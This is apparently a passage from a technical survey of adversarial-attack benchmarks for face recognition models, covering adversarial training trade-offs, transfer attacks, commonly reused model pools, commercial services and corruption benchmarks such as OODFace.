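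The median ℓ∞ change required for dodging PGD-AT with BIM is 10.34. This is larger than the budget of 8 used in training, so the protection extends somewhat past that budget. At a budget of 8, the attack makes fewer than half of PGD-AT's decisions wrong, whereas it would defeat an undefended model on practically every pair.

In exchange, PGD-AT makes about 520 wrong decisions on the 6,000 clean LFW pairs (about 91% accuracy), compared with about 18 for CosFace-IR. PGD-AT's fairly small training set, CASIA-WebFace, may explain a little of this gap, but SphereFace was trained on the same dataset and its public checkpoint reaches 98.2%.

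Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share p of comparisons come from a dodging attacker with full access and a budget of 8. CosFace-IR would be wrong on 0.3% of ordinary comparisons and on nearly all attacked ones. PGD-AT would be wrong on 8.7% of ordinary comparisons and on at most half of attacked ones. At that upper limit, the total error rates are equal when

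0.003(1 − p) + p = 0.087(1 − p) + 0.5p

which gives p = 14%. If the attack added no errors at all to PGD-AT's usual 8.7%, the answer would be 8%. The defended model thus makes fewer mistakes overall only if an attacker is behind at least one comparison in twelve, far more than a phone or a border gate is likely to see. This counts every mistake equally, and an operator who fears one successful attack more than a hundred false alarms would choose differently.

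*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) describes the same trade-off for ArcFace and CosFace models fine-tuned on attacked images, and attributes the loss of accuracy to distortions in the embedding space. It also lists later methods that reduce this loss, such as Adversarial Weight Perturbation and Feature-Denoising FaceNet.

### Defences that mislead the attack

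A defence can also score well by spoiling the attacker's gradient without making the model harder to mislead. JPEG compression, for example, describes each small block of the image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, so a gradient computed through it is useless. An attacker who leaves compression out of the calculation gets a usable gradient, but for a slightly different system, and compression may erase part of the attacker's changes to the image.

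With JPEG compression in front of the model, RobFR's dodging median was 1.36 under BIM and 0.75 under C&W. C&W measures change in the ℓ2 norm, so its figure is best compared with C&W's figures for other models. Those figures ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 for the undefended models in the two controlled series, so compression gave no visible protection against C&W.

An attacker who knows about the compression can do better than either approach above. They run the real compression in the forward pass but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. The gradient is approximate, but it points in a useful direction because the compressed image closely resembles the original. The same method works against RobFR's second input defence, which reduces the number of colour levels and also relies on rounding.

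The third, random resizing and padding, causes a different problem. The system changes the size and position of the face a little differently each time, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The adapted attack maximises the average distance over k draws:

(1/k) · Σ D(Tᵢ(x′), r)

where each Tᵢ is one random resizing. An image that works on average across many draws will probably also work on a new one. Ten draws per step make the attack ten times as expensive, which is affordable for a benchmark.

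Random defences also make it harder to define a successful attack. If an altered photograph passes on 20% of draws, a single test has an 80% chance of recording a failure, but an attacker with five tries has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting through at least once. Binary search is particularly unreliable because one lucky success at a small budget restricts the rest of the search to smaller budgets. A benchmark can fix this by testing each image on many draws and counting the attack as successful if the image passes on more than a stated share of them, such as half.

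Detectors and filters placed in front of the model also need to be tested against attackers with full access. The 2026 survey describes FaceGuard, a module that detects and removes adversarial changes without altering the verification model. It reports high detection accuracy, but that figure applies only to the attacks used in the test. An attacker with full access could add the detector's output to the attack objective and search for a change that both moves the embedding and passes the detector.

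Some results should make a reader suspect a flawed attack. With no limit on how much the attacker may change the image, impersonation must succeed every time, since the attacker could submit the reference photograph. A single-step attack shouldn't beat an iterative one under the same limit, and an attack with full access shouldn't do worse than one transferred from another model. If doubling the number of steps noticeably raises the success rate, the original attack used too few.

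### Testing RobFR's defended models again

Kim and colleagues tested four adversarially trained checkpoints from the RobFR library. All four use the IResNet50 backbone, were trained on CASIA-WebFace, and combine PGD training or TRADES with the ArcFace or CosFace loss. A fifth model, from Paik and colleagues, has a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the input. The models were tested on LFW at a FAR of 0.1%.

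| Model | Same-person pairs accepted | Threshold (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 38.9% | 0.590 |
| PGD, CosFace | 28.5% | 0.484 |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 12.8% | 0.918 |
| TRADES, CosFace | 51.9% | 0.768 |
| Certified model | 84.0% | 0.231 |

The four adversarially trained models reject between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs even without an attack. Ordinary models in the same paper accept about 99.7% of genuine pairs with almost no false accepts. RobFR assigns a minimum perturbation of zero to any pair the model already misclassifies, so three of the four models would have a median dodging perturbation of zero at this threshold. RobFR's large medians for adversarially trained models depend on thresholds chosen for best accuracy, and at such thresholds these four models accept between 7% and 17% of pairs showing different people.

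The high cosine thresholds help to explain the poor accuracy. An ordinary model gives images of two different people a cosine around zero. With the TRADES model trained with the ArcFace loss, one in six pairs of different people has a cosine above 0.785, because the embeddings are crowded into a small part of the sphere. Crowding keeps an attacker's changes from moving an embedding far, but it also makes people harder to tell apart. Something else may also be lowering this model's accuracy, which works out to about 71% at the best threshold, while the least accurate defended model in RobFR's paper reaches 85.0%. The cause could be the checkpoint itself or the way the images were prepared for it.

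Kim and colleagues tried two kinds of impersonation on all five models. The first alters a photograph using C&W's objective, but estimates the gradient from the model's responses instead of computing it. The second generates a new face that looks like someone else to a human viewer but is meant to match the victim. They ran the second attack once using similarity scores from the tested model and once as a pure transfer attack. The ranges below cover five sets of generated faces, grouped by sex and ethnicity.

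| Model | Altered photograph | Generated face, using scores | Generated face, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 2.27% | 0% | 0.46–3.95% |
| PGD, CosFace | 1.60% | 0% | 0.15–1.19% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 1.67% | 0% | 0.88–12.20% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 3.73% | 0% | 0.43–2.18% |
| Certified model | 25.53% | 75.65–91.18% | 11.60–39.34% |

The zeros may not indicate perfect protection, because the attack that produced them had more information than the transferred version and still did worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained models' scores are distributed so differently from those of the attacker's own model that they misdirect the attack. An attack that corrected for the difference might succeed more often.

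The threshold also contributes. At the looser thresholds that give the best accuracy, the transferred faces matched in 4% to 40% of cases on three of the adversarially trained models and in 47% to 83% of cases on the TRADES model with ArcFace. The altered-photograph results also don't come from a white-box test, because the attack estimated the gradient. An attacker with the real gradient should do at least as well.

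Attacks with generated faces succeeded against the certified model in most cases, which doesn't contradict its guarantee. One way to obtain such a guarantee is to build a network in which a pixel change of ℓ2 length s moves the embedding by at most K·s. By the triangle inequality, the straight-line distance to the reference then also changes by at most K·s. In the running example, the squared distance of 0.40 and threshold of 1.1 correspond to straight-line distances of 0.63 and 1.05, a gap of 0.42. No pixel change shorter than 0.42/K could therefore reverse that decision, whatever algorithm the attacker used.

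A guarantee of this kind rules out stronger attacks, which testing cannot do, but only for changes below the stated length. It does not cover generated faces, because they are not small alterations of any photograph. The altered photographs that misled the certified model in a quarter of cases had an average ℓ2 change of 6.71. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the crop has 112 × 112 pixels, that is about nine steps out of 255 per value, more than twelve times the 0.71 steps that C&W needed on the most resistant model in RobFR's loss series.

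## Attacks carried over from one model to another

Yang and colleagues ran transfer attacks between RobFR's 15 undefended models. The results form a matrix with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. The 15 cells on the diagonal are white-box attacks, because surrogate and target are the same model, and the other 210 are transfer attacks. A model with a high row average is useful to attackers, and one with a high column average is easy to mislead.

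The perturbation budget was 8 in the ℓ∞ norm and 4 in the normalised ℓ2 norm. Iterative attacks ran for 100 steps, compared with 20 in most of the white-box tests. These budgets are generous, since C&W with full access to ArcFace needed a median ℓ2 change of 0.79 for dodging, about a fifth of the transfer budget.

*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) gives part of one row of such a matrix, for the MIM attack computed on MobileFace with a perturbation of at most 8.

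| Target | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| MobileFace (white-box) | 99.2% | 100% |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.4% | 38.0% |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 44.2% | 70.5% |
| ResNet50 | 31.3% | 42.6% |

Impersonation succeeded more often than dodging on two of the three transfer targets, so it isn't always the harder goal for an attacker without access to the target model. In RobFR, ShuffleNetV1 and ResNet50 have looser thresholds than MobileNetV2, which makes impersonation easier and may explain the result.

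### Why a change computed on one model works on another

Let g_A be the gradient of the distance on the surrogate and g_B the gradient on the target. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε moves the image along g_A. For small changes, the distance on the target then grows by about

ε·‖g_B‖·cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. With the target's own gradient, the attacker would gain ε·‖g_B‖. The transferred change therefore works about as well as a white-box change that is shorter by the factor cos φ.

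If the budget is five times what a white-box attack needs, a cosine of 0.2 between the two models' gradients is enough for the attack to carry over. Two unrelated directions in an image with 37,632 values typically have a cosine of about 0.005, so the gradients have to agree, but only modestly. This is a rough estimate, because a network's response isn't linear over changes of this size.

### Landmark-guided cutout

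Yang and colleagues compared maps of the image regions that most affect each face recognition model's output. Given the same photograph, different models relied on different parts of the face. A pattern computed on one model may therefore do little to the regions that another model relies on.

Their remedy, landmark-guided cutout (LGC), covers parts of the face while computing the attack. At each step, the software picks four facial landmarks at random and sets a small square around each one to zero. It computes the gradient on the covered photograph, then applies the step to the uncovered one:

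xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇D(Mₜ ⊙ xₜ, r)))

Here Mₜ is 0 inside the squares and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel.

If the surrogate relies mainly on the eyes and the target on the nose and mouth, covering the eyes with the squares makes the surrogate's output depend on the rest of the face. Its gradient then gives useful directions for changing the nose and mouth. The squares move at every step, so after 100 steps the pattern includes effective changes to several regions. The method can also be added to MIM, where the covered pixels continue to change in the direction of the running total of earlier gradients.

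LGC transferred better than FGSM, BIM and MIM. It also transferred better than covering a random square of the same total area, so the position of the squares matters. This fits the explanation about different regions without proving it. LGC also improved two other transfer methods, one that randomly resizes the image at each step (DIM) and one that smooths the gradient (TIM). The benefit depended on the number and size of the squares. Yang and colleagues tried these settings on the same 15 models, so LGC's advantage may be somewhat smaller on other models.

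### Which models share weaknesses

Attacks transferred well within an architecture family, and best among the IResNet50 models. Yang and colleagues found that, within that family, attacks transferred well between models trained with additive margins, such as CosFace and ArcFace. Two of these models, AM-IR and CosFace-IR, have the same backbone and loss formula, so high transfer between them is unsurprising and is weak evidence about additive margins in general.

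Lightweight models such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy targets for transferred attacks. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) reports the same for ShuffleNetV2 and MobileFace, using images computed on ArcFace that change facial attributes instead of adding noise. These models may be easier to attack in general, not only by transfer. White-box impersonation needed a smaller median change on ShuffleNetV1 than on any of the other 14 models tested. When a small change is enough to fool the target model, a transferred attack needs less agreement between the gradients of the source and target models.

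Attacks computed on FaceNet transferred worst. Yang and colleagues point to its InceptionResNet backbone and triplet loss, and suggest that designers could limit transfer by choosing backbones and losses that differ from those of common public models. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, however, the best attack computed on FaceNet succeeded on 54.3% of images against ShuffleNetV2.

Input size could also contribute. Parlayıcı and colleagues used a FaceNet that takes images of 160 × 160 pixels, while the three other models in their main tests take 112 × 112. They computed a MIM attack in the usual way, then again as a coarser pattern of 128 × 128 cells enlarged to the full 256 × 256 photograph. With the same ℓ∞ budget, the coarser pattern raised success against FaceNet from 47.0% to 70.7%, while average success against the other three fell slightly, from about 63% to 60%. Much of FaceNet's apparent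 resistance therefore came from the fineness of the pattern. This experiment tested attacks against FaceNet, whereas Yang and colleagues' finding concerns attacks computed on it, but a mismatch in resolution could plausibly hinder transfer in both directions.

### How the choice of models changes the average

FaceNet also has no close relative in RobFR, and that alone would lower its average. The table averages the success rate against each model over the other three models in a pool of four. If every attack succeeded 80% of the time within an architecture family and 20% of the time between families, FaceNet would average 20%, and a model with one relative in the pool would average 40%.

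| Pool | Against a model from family A | Against a model from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from A, one from B | (80 + 80 + 20) / 3 = 60% | (20 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 20% |
| Two from A, two from B | (80 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 40% | (20 + 20 + 80) / 3 = 40% |

Models from family B look three times as robust as models from family A in the first pool but equally robust in the second, although no model has changed.

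For a family of n models in a pool of N, the average is

[80(n − 1) + 20(N − n)] / (N − 1)

At these invented rates, each of the five IResNet50 models in RobFR's pool of 15 would average 37%, and a model without relatives would average 20%.

A gap of this size can occur in real families. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) computed several attacks on IR152, a 152-layer residual network, and tested them on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity photographs.

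| Attack | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 57.6% | 27.6% | 27.0% |
| VMI | 56.9% | 26.4% | 27.7% |
| SSA | 62.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| SIA | 60.8% | 26.9% | 30.4% |

IRSE50 is also a residual network, with 50 layers, and it looks about twice as vulnerable as the other two. It might look about as vulnerable as they do if it were tested only with surrogates unrelated to it.

A benchmark can avoid the problem by reporting transfer within and between families separately. In the invented example, the rate between families is 20% for every model in both pools. The rate within a family matters more if attackers are likely to have a model from the target's family, as they would if the target were a product built on a popular public backbone. Another option is to report the highest rate any surrogate achieves, which suits an attacker who can try several images. Under this measure,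 adding a third model from family A changes nothing, but adding a second model from family B raises the rate against the first from 20% to 80%.

### Four models that many papers reuse

Much of the later work on transfer attacks uses a smaller pool than RobFR's, made up of IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. The attacker computes the adversarial image on three of these models and tests it on the fourth, and each model serves as the target in turn.

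The earliest known use is in *Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which generates eye shadow that makes one person match another. The four models are named in the description of the setup, but the choice isn't explained there. The method imitates transfer during training. In each round, it updates the makeup generator using all but one of the available surrogates, then checks whether the update also helps against the one left out. The final update combines both results, which favours makeup that works on models the generator hasn't yet been adjusted to.

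A year later, *Protecting Facial Privacy* (2022) cited Adv-Makeup for the choice of models and used the same rotation. It introduced AMT-GAN, which hides the attack in makeup copied from another photograph. The generator is trained to lower the average of 1 − cos(f(x′), f(r)) over the three surrogates. Averaging makes a change that helps on only one surrogate less attractive than one that helps on all three. These are some of its impersonation results on CelebA-HQ:

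| Images | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 12.7% | 6.2% |
| MIM | 45.8% | 25.0% | 2.6% | 45.9% | 29.8% |
| TIP-IM | 54.4% | 37.2% | 40.7% | 48.7% | 45.3% |
| AMT-GAN | 77.0% | 35.1% | 16.6% | 50.7% | 44.9% |

Which attack looks best depends on which four models are used. TIP-IM, an earlier method for protecting photographs, has a slightly higher average than AMT-GAN. Leaving out FaceNet would put AMT-GAN ahead, 54.3% to 46.8%, while leaving out IRSE50 would widen TIP-IM's lead to 42.2% against 34.2%.

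Another problem is that MobileFace accepted 12.7% of the unaltered photographs as the target person (first row of the table), although the thresholds are nominally set for a FAR of 1%. The test had only four target people, so a single target who resembles many others could raise this rate considerably.

Recent papers still use the same arrangement. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which generates faces with a text-guided diffusion model, computes its attack on three models and tests it on the fourth. For each of two datasets, it splits 1,000 source photographs of different people into five groups of 200 and assigns each group one target person. Each dataset therefore has 1,000 pairs but only five targets, so the results may not hold for other targets.

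Parlayıcı and colleagues use the rotation for dodging and average the results over the four targets. In their survey, four other methods from 2025 and 2026 reuse the inherited thresholds. Even with shared models and thresholds, results aren't comparable across papers because researchers prepare the photographs differently. Two papers in the survey report results for the same attack on the same dataset with the same nominal thresholds, and their results differ by up to 23.7 percentage points on one model.

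### Does reuse tune attacks to these four models?

The rotation keeps the target model out of the attack's computation, but researchers can still see the score on every target and adjust their method until all four improve. After five years of such adjustments, published attacks could be better suited to these models than to others.

Scores have risen. In *Protecting Facial Privacy*, AMT-GAN succeeded against FaceNet on 16.6% of CelebA-HQ photographs. In Adv-TGD's comparison, a 2024 method reached 61% to 63% against FaceNet on the two datasets tested. Either better attacks or tuning could explain the rise, and the two papers also used different targets.

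A better check is to try the same images on models that nobody used to develop the attacks. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this with three newer models: ArcFace with a ResNet-50 backbone, a MobileFaceNet and a ResNet-100. The four standard models date from 2016 to 2019. The table gives dodging success for MIM and for their own attack, which allows larger changes at some pixels than at others.

| Attack | Photograph | Four standard models | Three newer models |
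|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Whole, resized | 54.8% | 40.9% |
| MIM | Aligned crop | 24.4% | 1.9% |
| Variable budget | Whole, resized | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| Variable budget | Aligned crop | 86.0% | 35.1% |

Success rates fell in every row, so scores on the four standard models overstate how well these attacks work on newer ones. Tuning is a poor explanation for MIM's drop, because MIM dates from 2018 and was designed for general image classifiers. The newer models may be harder to mislead, or less similar to the surrogates. Tuning could have contributed to the variable-budget attack's larger drop on aligned crops (50.9 points, against 22.5 for MIM), but MIM started at only 24.4% and could not have fallen as far.

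If tuning were the main cause, newer attacks should lose most of their advantage over older ones on unfamiliar models. On whole photographs, the newer variable-budget attack led MIM by 38 points on the standard models and still led by 35 on the newer ones. On aligned crops, its lead fell from 62 points to 33 but remained large. This single comparison of two attacks doesn't settle the question. Testing about ten published methods on a few models kept out of development would give a much better answer.

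*Improving the Transferability* offers a partial alternative by adding a second version of each of the four models, labelled "adv" and presumably trained adversarially. When SIA attacks were computed on IR152, their success rate fell from 60.8% on the ordinary IRSE50 to 24.3% on its adv version, and from 26.9% to 12% on FaceNet. VMI was the best of these four attacks on every adv version, although it had not led on any of the ordinary targets in the table above. The adv versions make the test more varied but keep the same four architectures.

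### Commercial services

Transfer attacks are the main way to test a service whose weights are secret. To test commercial services, Yang and colleagues computed attack images with LGC on the four public checkpoints, using the ℓ∞ norm. The success rates against Microsoft's service were 76.7% for dodging and 65.0% for impersonation, but they don't explain whether these are averages over the four checkpoints or the results of the best one. Tencent's service was more resistant, but not enough for Yang and colleagues to call it reliable for security-critical use.

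These results describe the services as they were when the paper appeared in 2020 and 2021. A company can replace the model behind a service at any time, and an outside tester may not notice. Anyone choosing a provider today would need to repeat the test.

Parlayıcı and colleagues ran newer tests on Face++ and Amazon's Rekognition. One set of MIM images dodged the standard models 72.0% of the time with the whole photograph resized, and 13.0% of the time with aligned crops. The same set dodged Face++ 13.1% of the time, almost exactly the rate for aligned crops. Against Rekognition, two sets of images with whole-photograph scores of 100% and 72% succeeded only 18% and 8% of the time. Aligned crops gave better predictions, but these were still off by 23.8 points on average, compared with 7.2 for Face++. A benchmark that prepares photographs realistically can therefore predict results well for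 one service and poorly for another.

### What a transfer score bounds

At a given budget and threshold, three success rates always come in the same order:

measured transfer rate ≤ best rate possible without access ≤ best rate possible with full access

If attacks transfer at a high rate, the target is vulnerable even to an attacker who has only public models. A low rate shows only that this attack failed with these surrogates. Another surrogate might work better, especially one more similar to the target, as in FACESEC's experiments with attackers who knew the target's architecture.

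The same surrogates can succeed more often with a better method. On aligned crops, MIM dodged the three newer models only 1.9% of the time, which looks like near-perfect robustness. Parlayıcı and colleagues then included the alignment step in the gradient computation, which optimised the attack for the crop the target would receive. With the same surrogates and targets, MIM's success rate rose to 47.3%, and that of the variable-budget attack rose from 35.1% to 83.9%.

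A tester who has the target's weights can run a white-box attack at the same budget to see how much a better transfer attack might gain. Testers can't do this with a commercial service, and attackers have methods besides transfer. Kim and colleagues used the similarity scores returned by Amazon's face comparison service instead of transfer, and report success above 93% at its default threshold.

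## Fixed sets of altered images

The attacks described so far compute new images for each model, or at least for each surrogate. A test that needs less computation shows every model the same altered photographs and counts the wrong decisions. It needs no gradients, so it also works on commercial services, and it requires no more skill than measuring accuracy. The photographs may contain ordinary damage, such as blur and fog, or attacks computed in advance on other models.

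### Ordinary damage

*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers ordinary damage by altering three standard test sets, LFW, CFP-FP and YTF. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning photographs unlike those a model was trained on. The benchmark has 20 corruptions and 10 changes in appearance, each at five levels of severity, which makes 150 altered versions of each test set.

| Group | Alterations | Example, from mildest to most severe |
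|---|---|---|
| Lighting and weather | Brightness, contrast, saturation, fog, snow | Contrast reduced to 40%, then to 5% |
| Sensor | Defocus blur, colour shift, pixelation | Blur radius of 3, then 10 |
| Movement | Motion blur, zoom blur, facial distortion | Motion blur radius of 10, then 20 |
| Data and processing | Gaussian, impulse, shot, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise, JPEG compression | JPEG quality of 25, then 7 |
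| Occlusion | Random shapes, frost, spatter | Shapes covering 5% of the image, then 25% |
| Appearance | Younger or older, mouth or eyes open or closed, head turned left or right, fringe and glasses, makeup | A slight tilt of the head, then a side view |

A model's corruption score is its average accuracy over all types c and severities s:

Acc_cor = (1/20) · Σ_c (1/5) · Σ_s Acc(c, s)

The relative corruption error is the share of the original accuracy that the damage removes:

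RCE = (Acc_clean − Acc_cor) / Acc_clean

ArcFace has an accuracy of 99.50% on clean LFW pairs and 95.16% on corrupted ones, so its relative error is (99.50 − 95.16)/99.50, or 4.4%. For changes in appearance, Kang and colleagues use the same two formulas with 10 types instead of 20.

The benchmark covers 19 open models. Fifteen are the undefended models from RobFR, and the other four are newer: AdaFace, ElasticFace, TopoFR and the vision transformer TransFace. The table gives their results on LFW.

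| Model | Clean | 20 corruptions | Relative error | Salt-and-pepper noise | 10 appearance changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.8% | 95.2% | 4.6% | 87.1% | 97.5% |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| TransFace | 99.8% | 94.6% | 5.2% | 79.2% | 97.3% |
| ElasticFace | 99.8% | 94.4% | 5.4% | 82.5% | 97.3% |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 93.9% | 5.8% | 78.4% | 97.2% |
| ArcFace-IR | 99.7% | 93.3% | 6.4% | 74.5% | 97.2% |
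| AM-IR | 99.2% | 93.0% | 6.2% | 82.5% | 96.2% |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 92.5% | 6.8% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| TopoFR | 99.8% | 92.5% | 7.3% | 70.7% | 97.2% |
| MobileFace | 99.4% | 91.5% | 8.0% | 76.2% | 96.7% |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 91.2% | 8.5% | 69.0% | 97.0% |
| Softmax-IR | 99.5% | 91.2% | 8.4% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| SphereFace-IR | 99.6% | 90.7% | 8.9% | 65.2% | 96.9% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 99.2% | 89.5% | 9.8% | 63.5% | 96.2% |
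| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.4% | 88.8% | 10.7% | 59.5% | 96.7% |
| CosFace | 98.6% | 88.3% | 10.5% | 66.1% | 95.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.1% | 88.0% | 11.2% | 66.9% | 96.0% |
| MobileNet | 99.4% | 87.5% | 12.0% | 64.4% | 96.3% |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 84.6% | 13.8% | 62.8% | 94.8% |

AdaFace's lead may be larger than reported. The paper gives it an overall score of 95.2%, but AdaFace's results for the five severity levels average 96.8%. For ArcFace and the other models checked, the same average matches the overall score.

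In Kang and colleagues' results, resistance to corruption has a rank correlation of 0.72 with clean accuracy across the 19 models, which contradicts their conclusion that the two are unrelated. For changes in appearance, the correlation with clean accuracy is 0.97. The correlation for corruption is lower partly because of models such as TopoFR, which has the third-highest clean accuracy but ranks ninth on corrupted pairs.

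The backbone made more difference than the loss. In RobFR's controlled series, scores ranged from 87.5% to 93.9% across seven backbones trained with the CosFace loss, and from 90.7% to 93.9% across five losses on IResNet50. AM-IR and CosFace-IR, which share a backbone and a loss formula, differ by 0.9 points. If retraining typically causes a gap that large, it alone would spread seven models over about 2.2 points and five over about 1.9. The actual spreads were 6.4 points across backbones, about three times the estimate, and 3.2 across losses. Larger backbones didn't always score higher, since MobileFace, with 1.2 million parameters, slightly outscored ResNet50, with 40 million.

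### What the averages hide

Five of the 20 corruptions are forms of random noise, so noise accounts for a quarter of the score. ArcFace handles noise unusually well. Without those five types, it would fall from second place to seventh, behind TransFace, ElasticFace, TopoFR and two of RobFR's IResNet50 models. For choosing a model for an outdoor camera in a foggy place, the fog results are a better guide than the overall score. ElasticFace, FaceNet and TransFace all scored above 93% on fog.

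Half of LFW's pairs show the same person, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. At the highest level of salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, Softmax-IR scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing, yet its relative error was only 49%. Relative error can also make a model that is poor on unaltered images look better than it is. On CFP-FP, corruption lowered SphereFace's accuracy from 79.8% to 74.1%, a relative error of 7.1%. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.8%, a higher relative error of 9.4%, but it still made far fewer mistakes than SphereFace.

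The paper probably misstates its salt-and-pepper noise settings, which matters to anyone rebuilding the benchmark. It gives the share of affected pixels as 0.01% at the mildest level and 0.5% at the most severe. In a 112 × 112 pixel crop, 0.01% is about one pixel, which could hardly have lowered SphereFace's accuracy from 98.2% to 77.0%. The numbers are probably fractions, so the real range would be 1% to 50%.

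A more serious problem with the results for changes in appearance is that the editing software may have caused much of the loss in accuracy. At the mildest severity, AdaFace scored between 96.79% and 96.86% on all eight edits of age, expression and head position, about three points below its clean accuracy. Turning the head as far as the benchmark allows lowered its score by only another 0.1 points. Two commercial services, from Aliyun and Tencent, also scored between 96.4% and 96.8% on each of these edits. A slightly opened mouth, an aged face and a turned head are unlikely to all cause about the same number of errors. The software first rebuilds each photograph inside a generative model, and that step may have spoiled about 180 of the 6,000 pairs for every system. Rebuilding the photographs without editing them would show how much of the loss comes from the software.

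Kang and colleagues compared their artificial ageing with real photographs of younger and older people from AgeDB. Four models scored 96.1% to 96.6% on the artificial versions and 94.0% to 97.0% on the real ones. All eight scores on real photographs are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be in a test of 200 pairs, and a sample that small couldn't detect a difference of one or two percentage points.

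### Commercial services and undetected faces

The three commercial services, from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent, often returned no decision because they found no face in the damaged photograph. Kang and colleagues therefore report the share of pairs rejected, the accuracy on the rest, and an "actual accuracy" that counts every rejection as an error.

| Service | Clean accuracy | Rejected | Actual accuracy | Accuracy on accepted pairs, without salt-and-pepper noise |
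|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 99.7% | 35.3% | 64.3% | 99.2% |
| iFLYTEK | 98.0% | 25.7% | 69.7% | 93.2% |
| Tencent | 99.8% | 19.9% | 78.6% | 98.1% |

The last column is recalculated from the paper's results for each corruption. Aliyun rejected every pair with salt-and-pepper noise, so it had no accuracy on accepted pairs to report, but the paper entered zero. That zero lowered Aliyun's average enough to put Tencent first. With this corruption left out for all three services, Aliyun is the most accurate on the pairs it accepts, and Tencent accepts more pairs.

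The consequences of failing to detect a face depend on the use. If a door camera finds no face, a resident has to try again and a stranger stays outside, so counting the failure as an error when the two images show different people makes the system look less secure than it is. In surveillance, the same failure means the system misses a person.

These scores can't be compared directly with those of the open models. Kang and colleagues detected and aligned the faces in LFW first and added the damage afterwards, so the open models always received a well-positioned crop. The commercial services had to find the face in the damaged photograph. With Gaussian noise, Tencent's service rejected 48.9% of pairs but got 95.9% of the rest right, while the best open model got 93.2% of all pairs right. A complete system built on that open model would also need a detector, which might fail on many of the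 same photographs.

Repairing photographs before recognition helped mainly with noise. GFPGAN, a restoration network, raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across all models and corruptions, and by 20.7 points for salt-and-pepper noise. It raised SphereFace's average by 7.8 points but lowered AdaFace's by 2.1, perhaps because it altered facial details that AdaFace could still use.

Kang and colleagues also asked four general-purpose vision-language models whether two damaged photographs showed the same person. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.98% of the time and Qwen-VL-Plus 87.76%, while two open models did no better than guessing. Each score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 98, so the test probably had 98 pairs. With one mistake in 98, GPT-4o-mini's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 94% to almost 100%, which is too wide a range to rank it against the specialised models.

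### Does resistance to damage predict resistance to attack?

An attack can cause errors with a much smaller change to an image than random noise needs. The mildest Gaussian noise in OODFace has a standard deviation of about 20 steps out of 255, and it lowered CosFace-IR's accuracy only from 99.7% to 99.4%. In RobFR, Carlini and Wagner's attack reversed half of the same model's decisions on same-person pairs with a root-mean-square change of 0.85 steps, about a twenty-fourth the size of that noise.

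A model could still rank similarly on both benchmarks. They share 15 models, so anyone with the full RobFR results can check this. Among the five IResNet50 models trained with different losses, CosFace-IR was the most resistant both to corruption and to dodging with the basic iterative method. AM-IR was the least resistant to that attack but the third most resistant to corruption, ahead of Softmax-IR and SphereFace-IR.

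Adversarial training raised the change needed for dodging about sixfold in RobFR, but all seven adversarially trained models in OODFace did worse on corrupted photographs than the undefended Softmax-IR. They averaged between 73.9% and 82.8%, compared with 91.2% for Softmax-IR. The table compares Softmax-IR with two of the seven, which use the general methods TRADES and PGD-AT.

| Photographs | Softmax-IR | TRADES | PGD-AT |
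|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.5% | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| All corruptions | 91.2% | 80.6% | 78.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Low contrast | 89.9% | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| Random shapes over the face | 94.1% | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| Defocus blur | 87.7% | 83.9% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.8% | 79.1% | 71.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 64.7% | 68.3% | 61.0% |

Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this. Fog lowered Softmax-IR's accuracy by 9 points and that of the two defended models by 29 and 33. Blur lowered the defended models' accuracy by about 7 points and Softmax-IR's by 12. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes a model ignore fine patterns, which blur removes anyway, and depend more on broad differences between light and dark, which fog weakens. The three defences that only transform the input, such as JPEG compression, left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 90.7%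 to 91.2%.

Kim and colleagues' results for RobFR's TRADES model with the ArcFace loss work out to an accuracy of about 71% on clean LFW pairs, while Kang and colleagues report 94.9% for a model with the same description. If both used the same checkpoint, its weights don't explain the low figure, and a difference in how the images were prepared is the more likely cause.

### Attacks computed in advance

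A fixed set can also contain attacks. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) introduced TALFW, a copy of LFW with added noise that people can't see and that is computed to mislead even unfamiliar models. Testers use it the same way as LFW, and the difference between a model's accuracy on the two sets shows how much the noise affects it. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022), which used TALFW to test a defence, reports that the altered pairs mislead all four commercial services tried.

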